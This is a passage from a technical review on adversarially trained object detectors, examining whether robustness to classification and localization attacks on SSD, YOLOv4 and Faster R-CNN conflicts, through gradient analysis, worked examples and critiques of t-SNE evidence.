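# Conflict between classification and localization robustness in adversarially trained object detectors

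## Detectors, their losses and adversarial training

Object detection means finding every object of interest in an image and naming its kind. A detector for street scenes, for example, takes a photograph and returns a list of rectangles, each with a class such as "car" or "cyclist" and a confidence score. Neural networks do this well on ordinary images but very badly on adversarial examples, which are images altered by small, deliberately computed changes to the pixels. *LipSSD* (Lébé, Prudent et al., 2026) reports that such changes lowered a standard detector's score from 78.7 out of 100 on clean photographs to 1.8.

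The most common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer generates adversarial examples as the network learns and trains it on them. An image classifier can only get the class wrong, so the examples have a fairly obvious target. A detector can also get the box wrong, and an attacker can target either error. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) treats detection robustness as a multi-task problem and reports that the two kinds of attack point in partly different directions. Other researchers have since proposed training schemes that choose between the attacks or combine them. Whether the choice matters depends on what the two errors measure and how training uses them.

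### From pixels to boxes

A detector begins with a backbone, a stack of convolutional layers that turns the image's pixels into feature maps. A feature map is a grid of cells, and the numbers in each cell describe one patch of the image. Developers usually start with a backbone already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection. The heads are small branches on top of the backbone that turn features into class scores and box coordinates. *YOLOv4* (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) describes modern detectors in general as having these same parts, plus a "neck" that gathers feature maps from different depths.

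Robustness studies usually test SSD, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, which Liu, Anguelov and colleagues introduced in *SSD* (2015). SSD lays a fixed set of candidate rectangles, called default boxes, over every cell of several feature maps. For each default box, its prediction heads output one score per class and four numbers that move and resize the box. A grid of $m \times n$ cells with $k$ default boxes per cell and $c$ classes, including background, therefore yields $(c+4)kmn$ outputs. The Pascal VOC benchmark has 20 object classes and SSD adds one for background, so a cell with six default boxes produces 150 outputs.

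The four box numbers are relative to the default box. If the default box has centre $d^{cx}$ and width $d^{w}$, and the true box has centre $g^{cx}$ and width $g^{w}$, the network should output

$$\hat g^{cx} = \frac{g^{cx}-d^{cx}}{d^{w}}, \qquad \hat g^{w} = \log\frac{g^{w}}{d^{w}},$$

and likewise for the vertical position and the height.

SSD and the YOLO family are one-stage detectors, which go from feature maps to boxes in a single pass. Faster R-CNN (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015) has two stages. First, a region proposal network scans the feature map and considers nine candidate boxes ("anchors") at each position. The map typically has about 2,400 positions, so there are more than 20,000 candidates. The network gives each one an objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object. A second network then classifies the promising candidates and refines their edges.

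Training a detector requires a rule for matching candidate boxes to true objects. The rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. SSD matches each true object to the default box with the highest IoU, and to every other default box whose IoU exceeds 0.5. Faster R-CNN's proposal stage is stricter. It counts an anchor as positive if its IoU is above 0.7 and as negative if its IoU is below 0.3, and it leaves most anchors in between out of the loss.

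Detectors usually produce several candidate boxes for the same object. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes these near-duplicates at test time by keeping the box with the highest score, discarding others that overlap it heavily, and repeating with the next highest remaining box. Because NMS selects boxes by score, an adversarial perturbation that changes only the scores can still change which box is kept, and therefore where the detector places the object.

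The standard score is mean average precision (mAP). For each class, the evaluator ranks all detections in the test set by confidence and goes down the list. A detection is correct if its IoU with a true object of that class reaches a threshold and no earlier detection has been matched to that object. Average precision summarises the fraction of detections that are correct as the list covers more of the true objects, and mAP is the mean over classes. The robustness studies mostly set the threshold at 0.5. A box of the right size that is shifted sideways by a third of its width still has an IoU of exactly 0.5, so an attack that shifts boxes by less than this does not lower mAP. In *YOLOv3*, Redmon and Farhadi (2018) say that the makers of Pascal VOC deliberately set the threshold low to allow for inaccurate boxes in their own labels. They also complain that only the rank order within each class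 affects the score.

### What the two losses measure

During training there is no NMS and no mAP. The network instead minimises a loss, which in its general form is a sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}.$$

The classification loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ measures error in the predicted class. The localization loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$, often called the regression loss, measures error in the box coordinates. SSD gives the two equal weight and divides the sum by the number of matched boxes.

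SSD's classification loss is cross-entropy, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network assigns to the correct class. The loss is about 0.1 for a confident right answer with $p = 0.9$ and about 2.3 for a confident wrong one with $p = 0.1$. Its localization loss is smooth L1, which the survey *A Survey of Modern Object Detection Literature using Deep Learning* (2018) defines in two pieces.

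Let $x$ be the difference between a predicted and a true coordinate. The localization loss for that coordinate is $x^2/2$ when $|x| < 1$ and $|x| - 1/2$ otherwise. Its slope stays constant once the difference exceeds 1 in either direction, so one badly misplaced box can't dominate the total as it would under a squared error. Only boxes matched to an object enter the localization loss, since a box over empty road has no correct position.

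SSD's classification loss includes default boxes that are not matched to any object. SSD treats "background" as one more class, which it should assign to every unmatched box. Almost all default boxes are unmatched, so Liu and colleagues keep only the worst-classified unmatched boxes in the loss, up to three for each matched box. Up to three quarters of the terms in the loss therefore come from background boxes. An attacker can raise this loss by making the detector mistake a dog for a cat, a dog for background, or background for a dog.

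YOLOv4 splits the job differently. Choi and Tian (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, write its loss with three terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}.$$

The objectness loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}$ penalizes errors in predicting whether a box contains an object. The classification loss therefore has no background class and includes only boxes that contain an object. YOLOv4 uses the head from YOLOv3, in which, as Redmon and Farhadi explain, a box with no assigned object incurs only objectness loss. YOLOv3 also scores each class independently, so raising the score for "cat" needn't lower the score for "dog", unlike in SSD, where the class probabilities must add up to 1.

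The localization term differs as well. Where SSD compares coordinates one at a time, YOLOv4 uses a loss called CIoU,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = 1 - \text{IoU} + \frac{\rho^2}{c^2} + \alpha v,$$

in which $\rho$ is the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes, $c$ is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that encloses both, $v$ measures the mismatch in aspect ratio and $\alpha$ is a weight. This loss is much closer to what mAP checks than smooth L1 is.

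The term "classification loss" means two different things in this literature. In SSD, it includes the decision whether an object exists, so an attack on it can directly make the detector miss objects. In YOLOv4, it covers only the class of an existing object, and an attacker who wants the detector to miss objects would target the separate objectness loss. A finding that classification attacks are strong on SSD therefore doesn't carry over to YOLOv4 without further evidence. Faster R-CNN combines both arrangements. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes its objective as the class and box losses of the final detector plus a binary object-or-not loss and a box loss for the proposal network. The final detector's class loss also includes a background class.

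### Computing an attack

An attacker with no limits could replace the whole image, so researchers fix an attack budget, $\epsilon$, the most any pixel value may change, and require the perturbation $\delta$ to satisfy $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. Most detection studies set $\epsilon$ to 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, about 3 percent of the range. Lébé and colleagues instead limit the overall length of the perturbation, $\|\delta\|_2$, which allows a few pixels to change a lot, and their budgets of 3 and 5 can't be compared with the usual 8. Most studies also assume a white-box attacker, who has the network's weights and can compute any gradient.

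The cheapest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker computes the input gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, the derivative of the loss with respect to every pixel, and keeps only its sign:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x, y)).$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ the correct answer and $\theta$ the network's weights. For each pixel, the sign of the gradient indicates whether making it brighter or darker would raise the loss, and FGSM then moves all pixels at once by the full budget. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that FGSM was designed for speed and is often not the strongest attack available. The gradient describes the loss only close to the original image, so a full-sized step can overshoot.

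Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(\theta, x^{t}, y))\right).$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel changed by more than the budget to the nearest allowed value. Choi and Tian test with ten steps of size 1. Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, test with twenty steps, each a quarter of the budget.

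### Training against attacks

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put attack and defence into one formula:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathcal{L}(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the worst perturbation within the budget. In the outer minimization, the developer looks for weights for which even the worst perturbation does little damage. In practice, training alternates between the two. It holds the weights fixed and runs FGSM or PGD on a batch of images, then holds the altered images fixed and takes an ordinary training step on them. That step uses $\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, evaluated at the adversarial images. Each PGD step requires another forward and backward pass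 through the network, so Zhang and Wang, like Choi and Tian, train with a single FGSM step from a random starting point.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, because the loss is a very irregular function of the pixels. Mądry and colleagues argued that this matters less than it might seem. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no outliers. From this they conjectured that a network that withstands PGD will also withstand any other attack that uses only gradients. However, their experiments used small image classifiers with a single loss to maximise.

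With a detector, the inner and the outer loss can come apart. Lébé and colleagues write the two separately: the perturbation maximises an attack objective, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{atk}}$, and the weights minimise the detection loss. The developer has to pick the attack objective, and three choices recur:

- A classification attack maximises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ alone. Papers often label it $A_{\text{cls}}$.
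- A localization attack maximises $\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ alone. The usual label is $A_{\text{reg}}$ or $A_{\text{loc}}$.
- A combined-loss attack maximises the sum. Li and colleagues also test a version that weights each object according to how often its class occurs in the image.

The names "classification attack" and "localization attack" refer to the loss that the attacker uses and are a poor guide to the damage. Both heads use the same backbone features, and NMS combines their outputs, so a classification attack can spoil boxes and a localization attack can spoil labels. A detection also needs both a correct class and a good enough box, so an attack that ruins either one is enough to make it fail. On the undefended SSD of Lébé and colleagues, the classification attack reduced mAP from 78.7 to 1.8, and the localization attack reduced it to 2.6.

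The combined attack also doesn't weight the two losses as equally as its formula suggests. Where their gradients at a pixel have opposite signs, the one larger in magnitude determines whether FGSM brightens or darkens the pixel. For example, if the classification loss has a gradient of $+0.5$ and the localization loss has $-0.1$, the sum is $+0.4$, and FGSM brightens the pixel exactly as the classification attack would. If one loss has larger gradients nearly everywhere, the combined attack is almost the same as an attack on that loss alone.

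### Where a conflict could sit

A claim that classification robustness and localization robustness conflict can be about the input gradients. If $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}$ and $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$ disagree in sign at many pixels, no single perturbation within the budget can raise both losses as far as two separate ones could. This limits the attacker, and it becomes a problem for the developer only if training on examples that attack one loss leaves the detector vulnerable to examples that attack the other. Different gradient directions alone are also weak evidence of a conflict. Mądry and colleagues found that PGD runs on the same image and the same loss, from different starting points, ended in nearly orthogonal perturbations with almost equal loss.

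The conflict could also arise in the weight gradients. Let $g_c$ be the weight gradient of the total loss on an image altered by the classification attack, and let $g_l$ be the same gradient when the localization attack alters the image instead. A small training step of size $\eta$ against $g_c$ changes the loss on the localization-attacked image by about $-\eta\, g_c \cdot g_l$. Training on one attack therefore helps against the other when the product $g_c \cdot g_l$ is positive and hurts when it is negative. The product can have either sign whatever the input gradients are, because those are taken with respect to the image rather than the weights.

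The conflict could also show up in the finished model's scores. The model would have higher mAP under the classification attack and lower mAP under the localization attack than a detector trained the same way on a different mix of examples. This kind of conflict would matter most to anyone deploying a detector. But mAP at an IoU of 0.5 is an insensitive measure of it, since an attack can push boxes a fair way off their objects before the score changes.

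## How the input gradients of the two losses differ

On a detector trained only on clean images, an attack on either loss harms both tasks. Zhang and Wang observed this on SSD and also found that the input gradients of the two losses point in different directions. Both observations follow from the way a detector is built, although they look contradictory.

### Why an attack on one loss harms both tasks

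The shared backbone links the two input gradients. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel, and let $u_{\text{cls}}$ and $u_{\text{loc}}$ be the derivatives of the two losses with respect to the features. By the chain rule, the input gradients are

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = J^\top u_{\text{cls}}, \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = J^\top u_{\text{loc}}.$$

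Both gradients contain the same matrix $J$. If some pixel patterns change the features far more than others do, those patterns tend to dominate both gradients, though the heads determine their sign in each. Zhang and Wang similarly note that every task built on the backbone shares its weaknesses.

Non-maximum suppression (NMS) couples classification and localization again at test time. Suppose a detector has two candidate boxes for a dog that overlap enough for NMS to treat them as duplicates. Box A has a score of 0.9 and an IoU of 0.8 with the dog, and box B has a score of 0.6 and an IoU of 0.45. NMS keeps A and discards B. If a perturbation lowers A's score to 0.5 without moving either box, NMS keeps B instead, and the detection fails at the usual IoU threshold of 0.5. Conversely, a localization attack can drive two near-duplicates apart until NMS no longer treats them as the same object.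 Both then survive, and the evaluator counts at least one of them as a false detection.

### Why the gradients still differ

*Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), which adopts Zhang and Wang's two attacks, gives the classification and localization losses for SSD-type detectors. Only the classification loss includes background boxes.

Even within one object, classification and localization rely on different pixels. *Revisiting the Sibling Head in Object Detector* (2020) reports that features in some salient areas of an object are very informative for classification, while features near its boundary are better for predicting the box. *Rethinking the Misalignment Problem in Dense Object Detection* (2021) similarly describes classification as concentrating on a salient part, such as a person's head, and box prediction as sensitive to the whole object, especially its border. Both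 papers address accuracy on ordinary images.

In *ODSmoothGrad*, Gwon and Howell (2023) mapped the input gradients for objects that Faster R-CNN and the one-stage detector RetinaNet had found with high confidence. They computed the gradient of the class score and of each of the four box edges, averaged over 20 noisy copies of the image. To check the maps, they divided each object's outline into thirds and compared, for example, how much of the left edge's map fell in the left third and how much in the middle. The maps for the edges tended to lie on the matching side of the object.

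In *DExT*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2022) found a less regular pattern. Their maps for EfficientDet, another one-stage detector, only sometimes matched the box edges. They also compared SSD detectors with different backbones, trained to find marine debris. With the VGG16 backbone, which Zhang and Wang also use in their main experiments, the map for the top edge highlighted the upper half of the box and the map for the bottom edge highlighted the lower half. They found no such match with the other backbones in the ten images they sampled.

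These maps show where a gradient is large, but FGSM uses only its sign. Gwon and Howell build on a method that takes absolute values. One of the methods that Padmanabhan and colleagues use, guided backpropagation, blocks negative signals as they pass back through the network. The maps therefore help explain why the two gradients differ, but they don't show whether the gradients oppose each other.

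The localization gradient can also change sign easily, because a predicted box edge can be wrong in either direction. With smooth L1, a small error $e$ in a coordinate adds $e^2/2$ to the loss, and the input gradient of this term is $e$ times the gradient of the predicted coordinate. An attack pushes the left edge further left if it is slightly too far left and further right if it is slightly too far right, and the term's gradient has opposite signs at every pixel in the two cases. For a well-fitted box, $e$ is close to zero, so the random noise at the start of an attack can determine which of two opposite perturbations results. The angle between the input gradients of the two losses at one starting point may therefore be quite different a small step away.

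### A four-pixel example

The cost of disagreement to an attacker is easiest to see in an image with four pixels. Suppose both losses are linear in the pixels, with gradients

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = (3,\, -1,\, 2,\, 0.5), \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = (-1,\, 2,\, 1,\, -1),$$

and the attacker changes each pixel by 1. The cosine between two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Here the dot product is −3.5 and the lengths are about 3.77 and 2.65, so the cosine is about −0.35. The signs agree only at the third pixel.

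The classification attack follows the signs of the classification gradient and changes the pixels by (+1, −1, +1, +1). This raises the classification loss by 3 + 1 + 2 + 0.5 = 6.5 but changes the localization loss by −1 − 2 + 1 − 1 = −3, so the boxes improve. The combined-loss attack follows the signs of the summed gradient, (2, 1, 3, −0.5).

| Attack | Pixel changes | Classification loss | Localization loss | Sum |
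|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | +1, −1, +1, +1 | +6.5 | −3 | +3.5 |
| Localization | −1, +1, +1, −1 | −2.5 | +5 | +2.5 |
| Combined-loss | +1, +1, +1, −1 | +3.5 | +3 | +6.5 |

Only the combined-loss attack raises both losses. It achieves a little over half of the possible rise in classification loss and three fifths of the possible rise in localization loss. For linear losses, it always gives the largest possible rise in their sum. Because the gradients disagree, the attacker can't maximize both losses at once, but one perturbation can still do considerable damage to both tasks.

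A low cosine between the two gradients does not necessarily weaken an attack on both losses. With gradients of (3, 2, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 2), the cosine is 0, yet raising all four pixels by 1 increases the losses by 5 and 3, the most that either could gain from changes of that size. The attacker has to trade one loss against the other only at pixels where both gradients are nonzero and have opposite signs. If classification depended only on a person's head and localization only on the rest of the outline, the gradients would be perpendicular, and a combined-loss attack could damage both tasks as much as separate attacks could. Evidence that the tasks use different parts of an object is therefore evidence that their gradients differ, but not that the tasks conflict.

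### Measurements on SSD

In Zhang and Wang's experiments, the clean-trained SSD falls from 72.1 mAP to 1.5 under the classification attack and to 0.0 under the localization attack, both with a budget of 8. Because these scores can't show which task failed, Zhang and Wang also measured each task separately, before NMS. They computed the class accuracy and the mean IoU between predicted and true boxes for candidates whose default boxes overlap a true object with an IoU above 0.5. They did this for clean images and for images altered by one PGD step with a budget of 8.

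The classification attack and the localization attack each made both the labels and the boxes worse. Zhang and Wang call this a transfer of attacks across tasks and give its size only in a chart. Because these measurements don't involve NMS, the harm to the other task must pass through the shared backbone. The effect is also visible after NMS in their example images, where a classification attack with a budget of only 2 produced a false "chair" whose box fitted none of the main objects.

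In the four-pixel example, the classification attack improved the boxes, but on the real SSD it made them worse on average. If the losses were roughly linear over the step, this would mean that the two gradients agree in sign more than they disagree when each pixel is weighted by its effect on localization. But a step of 8 may well be too large for a linear approximation. The attack might then harm the boxes because it corrupts the features so badly that neither head can use them. The comparison includes clean images and the two attacks but no random noise of the same size, which would have shown how much harm a change aimed at neither loss does.

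Zhang and Wang also compared the two gradients element by element in a scatter plot. Each point is one pixel value, with its classification gradient on one axis and its localization gradient on the other. Perfectly aligned gradients would form a rising line through the origin, and opposed gradients a falling one. They report that the gradients have different ranges of values, and infer that the losses may be out of balance. They also report that the points don't follow the diagonal, and infer that the gradients may conflict.

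The difference in range matters only to an attack that uses the combined loss, and the missing diagonal in the plot is weak evidence of conflict. Two unrelated gradients would also produce a shapeless cloud, with opposite signs at about half of the pixels. In these experiments, SSD takes images of 300 by 300 pixels in three colours, so each gradient has 270,000 components. The cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions typically has a magnitude of about 0.002. A cosine of 0.1 would look just as shapeless on the plot but would clearly show that the losses share some directions. An average cosine over many images would distinguish these cases, but Zhang and Wang don't give one in their main text.

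The measurements also come from a detector that had no adversarial training. Adversarial training changes the weights and therefore the input gradients, so the angle may differ in the robust detectors that the dispute is about. Whether the angle matters in those detectors depends on how the attacks affect the weights.

### What the t-SNE plots show

Zhang and Wang also plotted where the attacks end up, using t-SNE, a method that places high-dimensional data points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. They started attacks on a single clean image from random points within the budget and coloured each resulting adversarial example by the loss it was built to raise. The two colours partly overlapped. They interpret the overlap as further evidence that the tasks affect each other, and the large separate regions as evidence that the gradients are misaligned.

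Choi and Tian made the same kind of plot for YOLOv4 with an image from KITTI, a dataset of street scenes for autonomous driving research. The classification and localization clouds did not overlap. Examples built against the objectness loss lay between them and partly overlapped each, which motivated Choi and Tian's work on objectness attacks. They conclude from the gap that an example built against the classification or localization loss is unlikely to affect both tasks. They acknowledge in a footnote that the gap does not rule out such an example and that more samples might contain one.

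Choi and Tian's scores show little difference between the two attacks. With ten PGD steps and a budget of 8, the localization attack lowers YOLOv4's mAP on KITTI by 10.66 points from 80.10, and the classification attack lowers it by 9.59. On COCO_traffic, a subset of the COCO photographs with eight classes of road objects, the drops are 3.24 points for localization and 3.58 for classification, from 66.10. These scores don't refute Choi and Tian, because the attacks could cause different failures that mAP doesn't distinguish. Choi and Tian suggest that the misalignment is milder on COCO_traffic than on KITTI as a possible explanation for their training results, but they don't measure it.

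The bigger problem is that t-SNE can produce the same clearly clustered plot from data with strongly separated clusters and from data whose clusters are barely separate, as Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*. This happens because adding a constant to all the squared distances between points leaves the output unchanged. If the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, adding 100 makes them 101 and 104, which are almost equal, yet t-SNE can produce exactly the same picture. Bergam and colleagues built such a dataset to imitate real measurements of 2,638 cells. Its plot was practically indistinguishable from the plot of the real data, although its clusters were much weaker.

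They also proved that t-SNE is unstable when all the points are nearly the same distance apart, as often happens in high dimensions. They started with 200 equidistant points and altered the distances so slightly that the squared distances in any two versions agreed to within 1 percent, but the resulting plots were strikingly different.

Adversarial examples around one image could easily be data of this kind. Mądry and colleagues found that repeated PGD runs on the same loss produced nearly orthogonal perturbations, and orthogonal perturbations of equal length are equally far apart. Two perturbations of length $r$ with cosine $s$ have a squared distance of $2r^2(1-s)$. If the cosine were 0.05 between attacks on the same loss and 0 between attacks on different losses, the squared distances would differ by only 5 percent, and t-SNE might still draw two separate clouds. This reasoning assumes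 that the plots compare pixel values, but Choi and Tian's "high-dimensional representations" could also mean features inside the network.

The theorems establish what can happen but don't prove that it happened in either plot. Bergam and colleagues' imitation data also keep the original order of the distances, from nearest to farthest. A clean split between two clouds is therefore still some evidence that examples built against the same loss are closer to each other than to the rest, but it is very poor evidence of how much closer they are.

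Each plot also covers only one image, which Choi and Tian call typical. The overlap on SSD and the gap on YOLOv4 could reflect the detectors, the datasets, the choice of image or the t-SNE settings. Like Zhang and Wang, Choi and Tian give no average cosine in their main text. It would also have helped to compute the localization loss on classification-attacked images across a whole test set, and the classification loss on localization-attacked images, since this directly measures whether one perturbation raises both losses.

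### From a higher loss to a failed detection

Comparing loss gradients is useful only to the extent that raising a loss makes detections fail. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning*, Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026) argue that raising the classification loss does not reliably do this. Their paper is about repairing detectors with a backdoor, a hidden fault that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger pattern, but their argument applies to any attack that maximises classification loss.

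An object disappears when all its class scores fall below the detection threshold, and the detector misclassifies it when the score of a wrong class rises above the threshold. In each case the highest of the relevant scores decides. Suppose the detector scores classes independently, and let $\sigma(z_c)$ be the score of class $c$, which the function $\sigma$ computes from the raw output $z_c$. For a box whose true class is $y$, the input gradient of the classification loss is

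$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = (\sigma(z_y) - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{c \neq y} \sigma(z_c)\,\nabla_x z_c.$$

Following this gradient lowers the true class's score and raises each wrong class's score in proportion to its current value. If the true class has the highest score, an attacker who wants the object to vanish only needs to lower that score.

Dunnett and colleagues construct an example with one wrong class, whose gradient is independent of the true class's. If the true class has a score of 0.9 and the wrong class 0.1, the formula weights the true class's gradient by −0.1 and the wrong class's by +0.1, so the attack puts as much weight on raising the wrong score as on lowering the true one. If the two gradients are perpendicular and equally long, the attack's direction is 45 degrees away from the one that makes the object vanish fastest. In their misclassification example,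 which has two wrong classes, following the loss gradient raises both wrong scores, although the attacker needs only the leading one to cross the threshold.

These constructed cases prove only that the directions can differ. Dunnett and colleagues don't measure the angles in trained detectors. If the classes depend on different pixels, the mismatch may also weaken an FGSM attack very little, for the same reason that perpendicular gradients don't weaken it in the four-pixel image. Dunnett and colleagues expect a similar problem with softmax scores, which SSD uses, because lowering the correct class's probability is not the same as pushing a particular score across the threshold.

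The gradient of a loss summed over all boxes is the sum of the target object's contribution, $t$, and the contribution from everything else in the image, $n$. If $n$ is at most $\beta$ times as long as $t$, and $|t \cdot n| \le \rho \|t\|^2$ with $\rho$ between 0 and 1, then the cosine between $t$ and the whole gradient is at least $(1-\rho)/(1+\beta)$. For example, if $n$ is perpendicular to $t$ and three times as long, the bound is 0.25 and the actual cosine is about 0.32. The attacker then mostly changes pixels that have little to do with the target.

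Other objects can dilute both of SSD's losses in this way, but background boxes dilute only the classification loss. Part of the angle between SSD's two input gradients may therefore come from background boxes rather than from a conflict between classifying and localizing objects.

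## How the two attacks pull the weights during training

A disagreement between the two input gradients matters to a developer only if it carries over to the weight gradients. It may not, because the same change in the weights can reduce both losses even when their input gradients are opposite at every pixel. Zhang and Wang assume that the disagreement does carry over, and conclude from their pixel-level plots that misaligned gradients can interfere with adversarial training.

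### Opposed in the pixels, aligned in the weights

A convolutional backbone applies the same weights at every position in the image. Suppose a backbone has one weight, $w$, and the image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$. The features are $h_1 = wx_1$ and $h_2 = wx_2$. The classification head outputs $2h_1 - h_2$ and the localization head outputs $2h_2 - h_1$. Both outputs should equal 1, and each loss is half the squared error.

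With $w = 0.5$ and both pixels at 1, the input gradients are

$$\nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = (-0.5,\; 0.25), \qquad \nabla_x \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = (0.25,\; -0.5).$$

The image gradients of the two losses have opposite signs at both pixels, and their cosine is −0.8. With a budget of 0.2, the classification attack changes the image to (0.8, 1.2) and the localization attack changes it to (1.2, 0.8). But each loss has a weight gradient of −0.32 on both attacked images, so raising $w$ lowers both losses on both images. Training on either attack therefore also helps against the other.

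Conversely, the tasks can conflict in the weights even when the two attacks are identical. If the localization head instead outputs $h_1 - 2h_2$ and its target is 0, the input gradients agree in sign at both pixels, so the two attacks produce the same altered image. On that image the weight gradients are −0.32 for classification and +1.28 for localization, so any change in $w$ that lowers one loss raises the other.

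In a real network the reason is the same. The backbone's weight gradients contain the same feature derivatives $u_{\text{cls}}$ and $u_{\text{loc}}$ as the input gradients, but in place of $J$, which links the features to the pixels, they have a matrix $K$ that links the features to the weights. On a single image, the two inner products are

$$u_{\text{cls}}^\top JJ^\top u_{\text{loc}} \quad \text{(pixels)}, \qquad u_{\text{cls}}^\top KK^\top u_{\text{loc}} \quad \text{(weights)},$$

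and nothing forces them to have the same sign.

### The four weight gradients

Let $x_C$ be the image after a classification attack and $x_L$ the same image after a localization attack. A detector has two losses, and each has a weight gradient on each image:

$$g_{\text{cls}}(x_C), \quad g_{\text{loc}}(x_C), \quad g_{\text{cls}}(x_L), \quad g_{\text{loc}}(x_L).$$

The gradient of the total loss is $g_{\text{cls}}(x_C) + g_{\text{loc}}(x_C)$ on one image and $g_{\text{cls}}(x_L) + g_{\text{loc}}(x_L)$ on the other. Multiplying out the inner product of these sums gives four terms, which can be nonzero in different parts of the network:

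| Inner product | Backbone | Classification head | Localization head |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g_{\text{cls}}(x_C) \cdot g_{\text{cls}}(x_L)$ | any sign | any sign | zero |
| $g_{\text{loc}}(x_C) \cdot g_{\text{loc}}(x_L)$ | any sign | zero | any sign |
| $g_{\text{cls}}(x_C) \cdot g_{\text{loc}}(x_L)$ | any sign | zero | zero |
| $g_{\text{loc}}(x_C) \cdot g_{\text{cls}}(x_L)$ | any sign | zero | zero |

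The zeros appear because the weights of the classification head have no effect on the localization loss, and vice versa. In SSD, whose heads are separate, the two tasks can therefore conflict only in the backbone. In Faster R-CNN, the two outputs also share some layers after the backbone, so the tasks can conflict there too. A negative product within one head would indicate a different kind of conflict, such as when learning to place boxes on one altered image makes their placement worse on the other.

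The third product in the table is the closest measure of the claimed conflict. By Danskin's theorem, if an attack finds the worst image within the budget, the weight gradient of the worst-case loss is the weight gradient at that image. So $g_{\text{cls}}(x_C)$ is the gradient of the worst-case classification loss, and $g_{\text{loc}}(x_L)$ is the gradient of the worst-case localization loss. If their product in the backbone is negative, a small gradient descent step on only one of these losses raises the other.

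But training on $x_C$ uses the total loss, so the other products count as well. Suppose the four products, in the order of the table, are +4, +1, −2 and −1. Their sum is +2, so a small step on $x_C$ lowers the total loss on $x_L$. The localization loss on $x_L$ depends on only the second and third products. It changes in proportion to −(1 − 2) = +1, so it rises, and the detector's boxes get worse even though the total loss falls. Classification and localization robustness conflict in this way only if the third product is negative and large enough to outweigh the second.

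Setting the attack budget to zero separates the effect of the attacks from the ordinary tension between the two tasks. Both altered images are then the original image, $x$, and the four products add up to the squared length of the total gradient. This sum can't be negative, so a negative total must come from the perturbations. The third product becomes $g_{\text{cls}}(x) \cdot g_{\text{loc}}(x)$, which can be negative without any attack. If it is, some of the conflict exists in ordinary detector training.

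### Evidence from training on one attack

No published study appears to have measured these products between the two attacks in a detector. Zhang and Wang's scatter plot shows gradients with respect to pixels, and Choi and Tian's t-SNE plots compare adversarial examples. Even so, *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning* (2021) keeps only one of the two attacks because of a "potential conflict" between their gradients.

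Zhang and Wang's own training results are some evidence against a strong conflict. They trained one SSD only on classification attacks and another only on localization attacks, then tested both with a budget of 8. Each detector had a higher mAP than the other under the attack it had not trained on. Under the localization attack, training on classification attacks raised mAP from 0.0 to 32.2, while training on localization attacks raised it to only 26.5. Under the classification attack, training on localization attacks raised mAP from 1.5 to 23.7, while training on classification attacks raised it to only 21.8.

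If each attack pulled the weights away from robustness to the other, the scores should show the opposite pattern. Another training run might reverse the margins of 5.7 and 1.9 points, especially the second, but the gains over the undefended detector are too large for that. The scores still can't be used to determine the sign of any inner product at a particular moment, because a detector that starts near zero may gain against both attacks early on and later trade robustness to one for robustness to the other. The mAP scores also don't separate improvements in classification from improvements in localization.

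### Clean images against adversarial images

The nearest direct measurements, in Dong, Wei and Lin's *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (2022), compare adversarial images with clean ones. Dong and colleagues wanted to explain why adversarial training lowers a detector's accuracy on clean images so much. An SSD that scores 77.5 mAP on clean images scores 48.0 after Zhang and Wang's training scheme, which uses whichever of the two attacks produces the higher total loss. Dong and colleagues suspected that clean and adversarial images require different changes to the weights.

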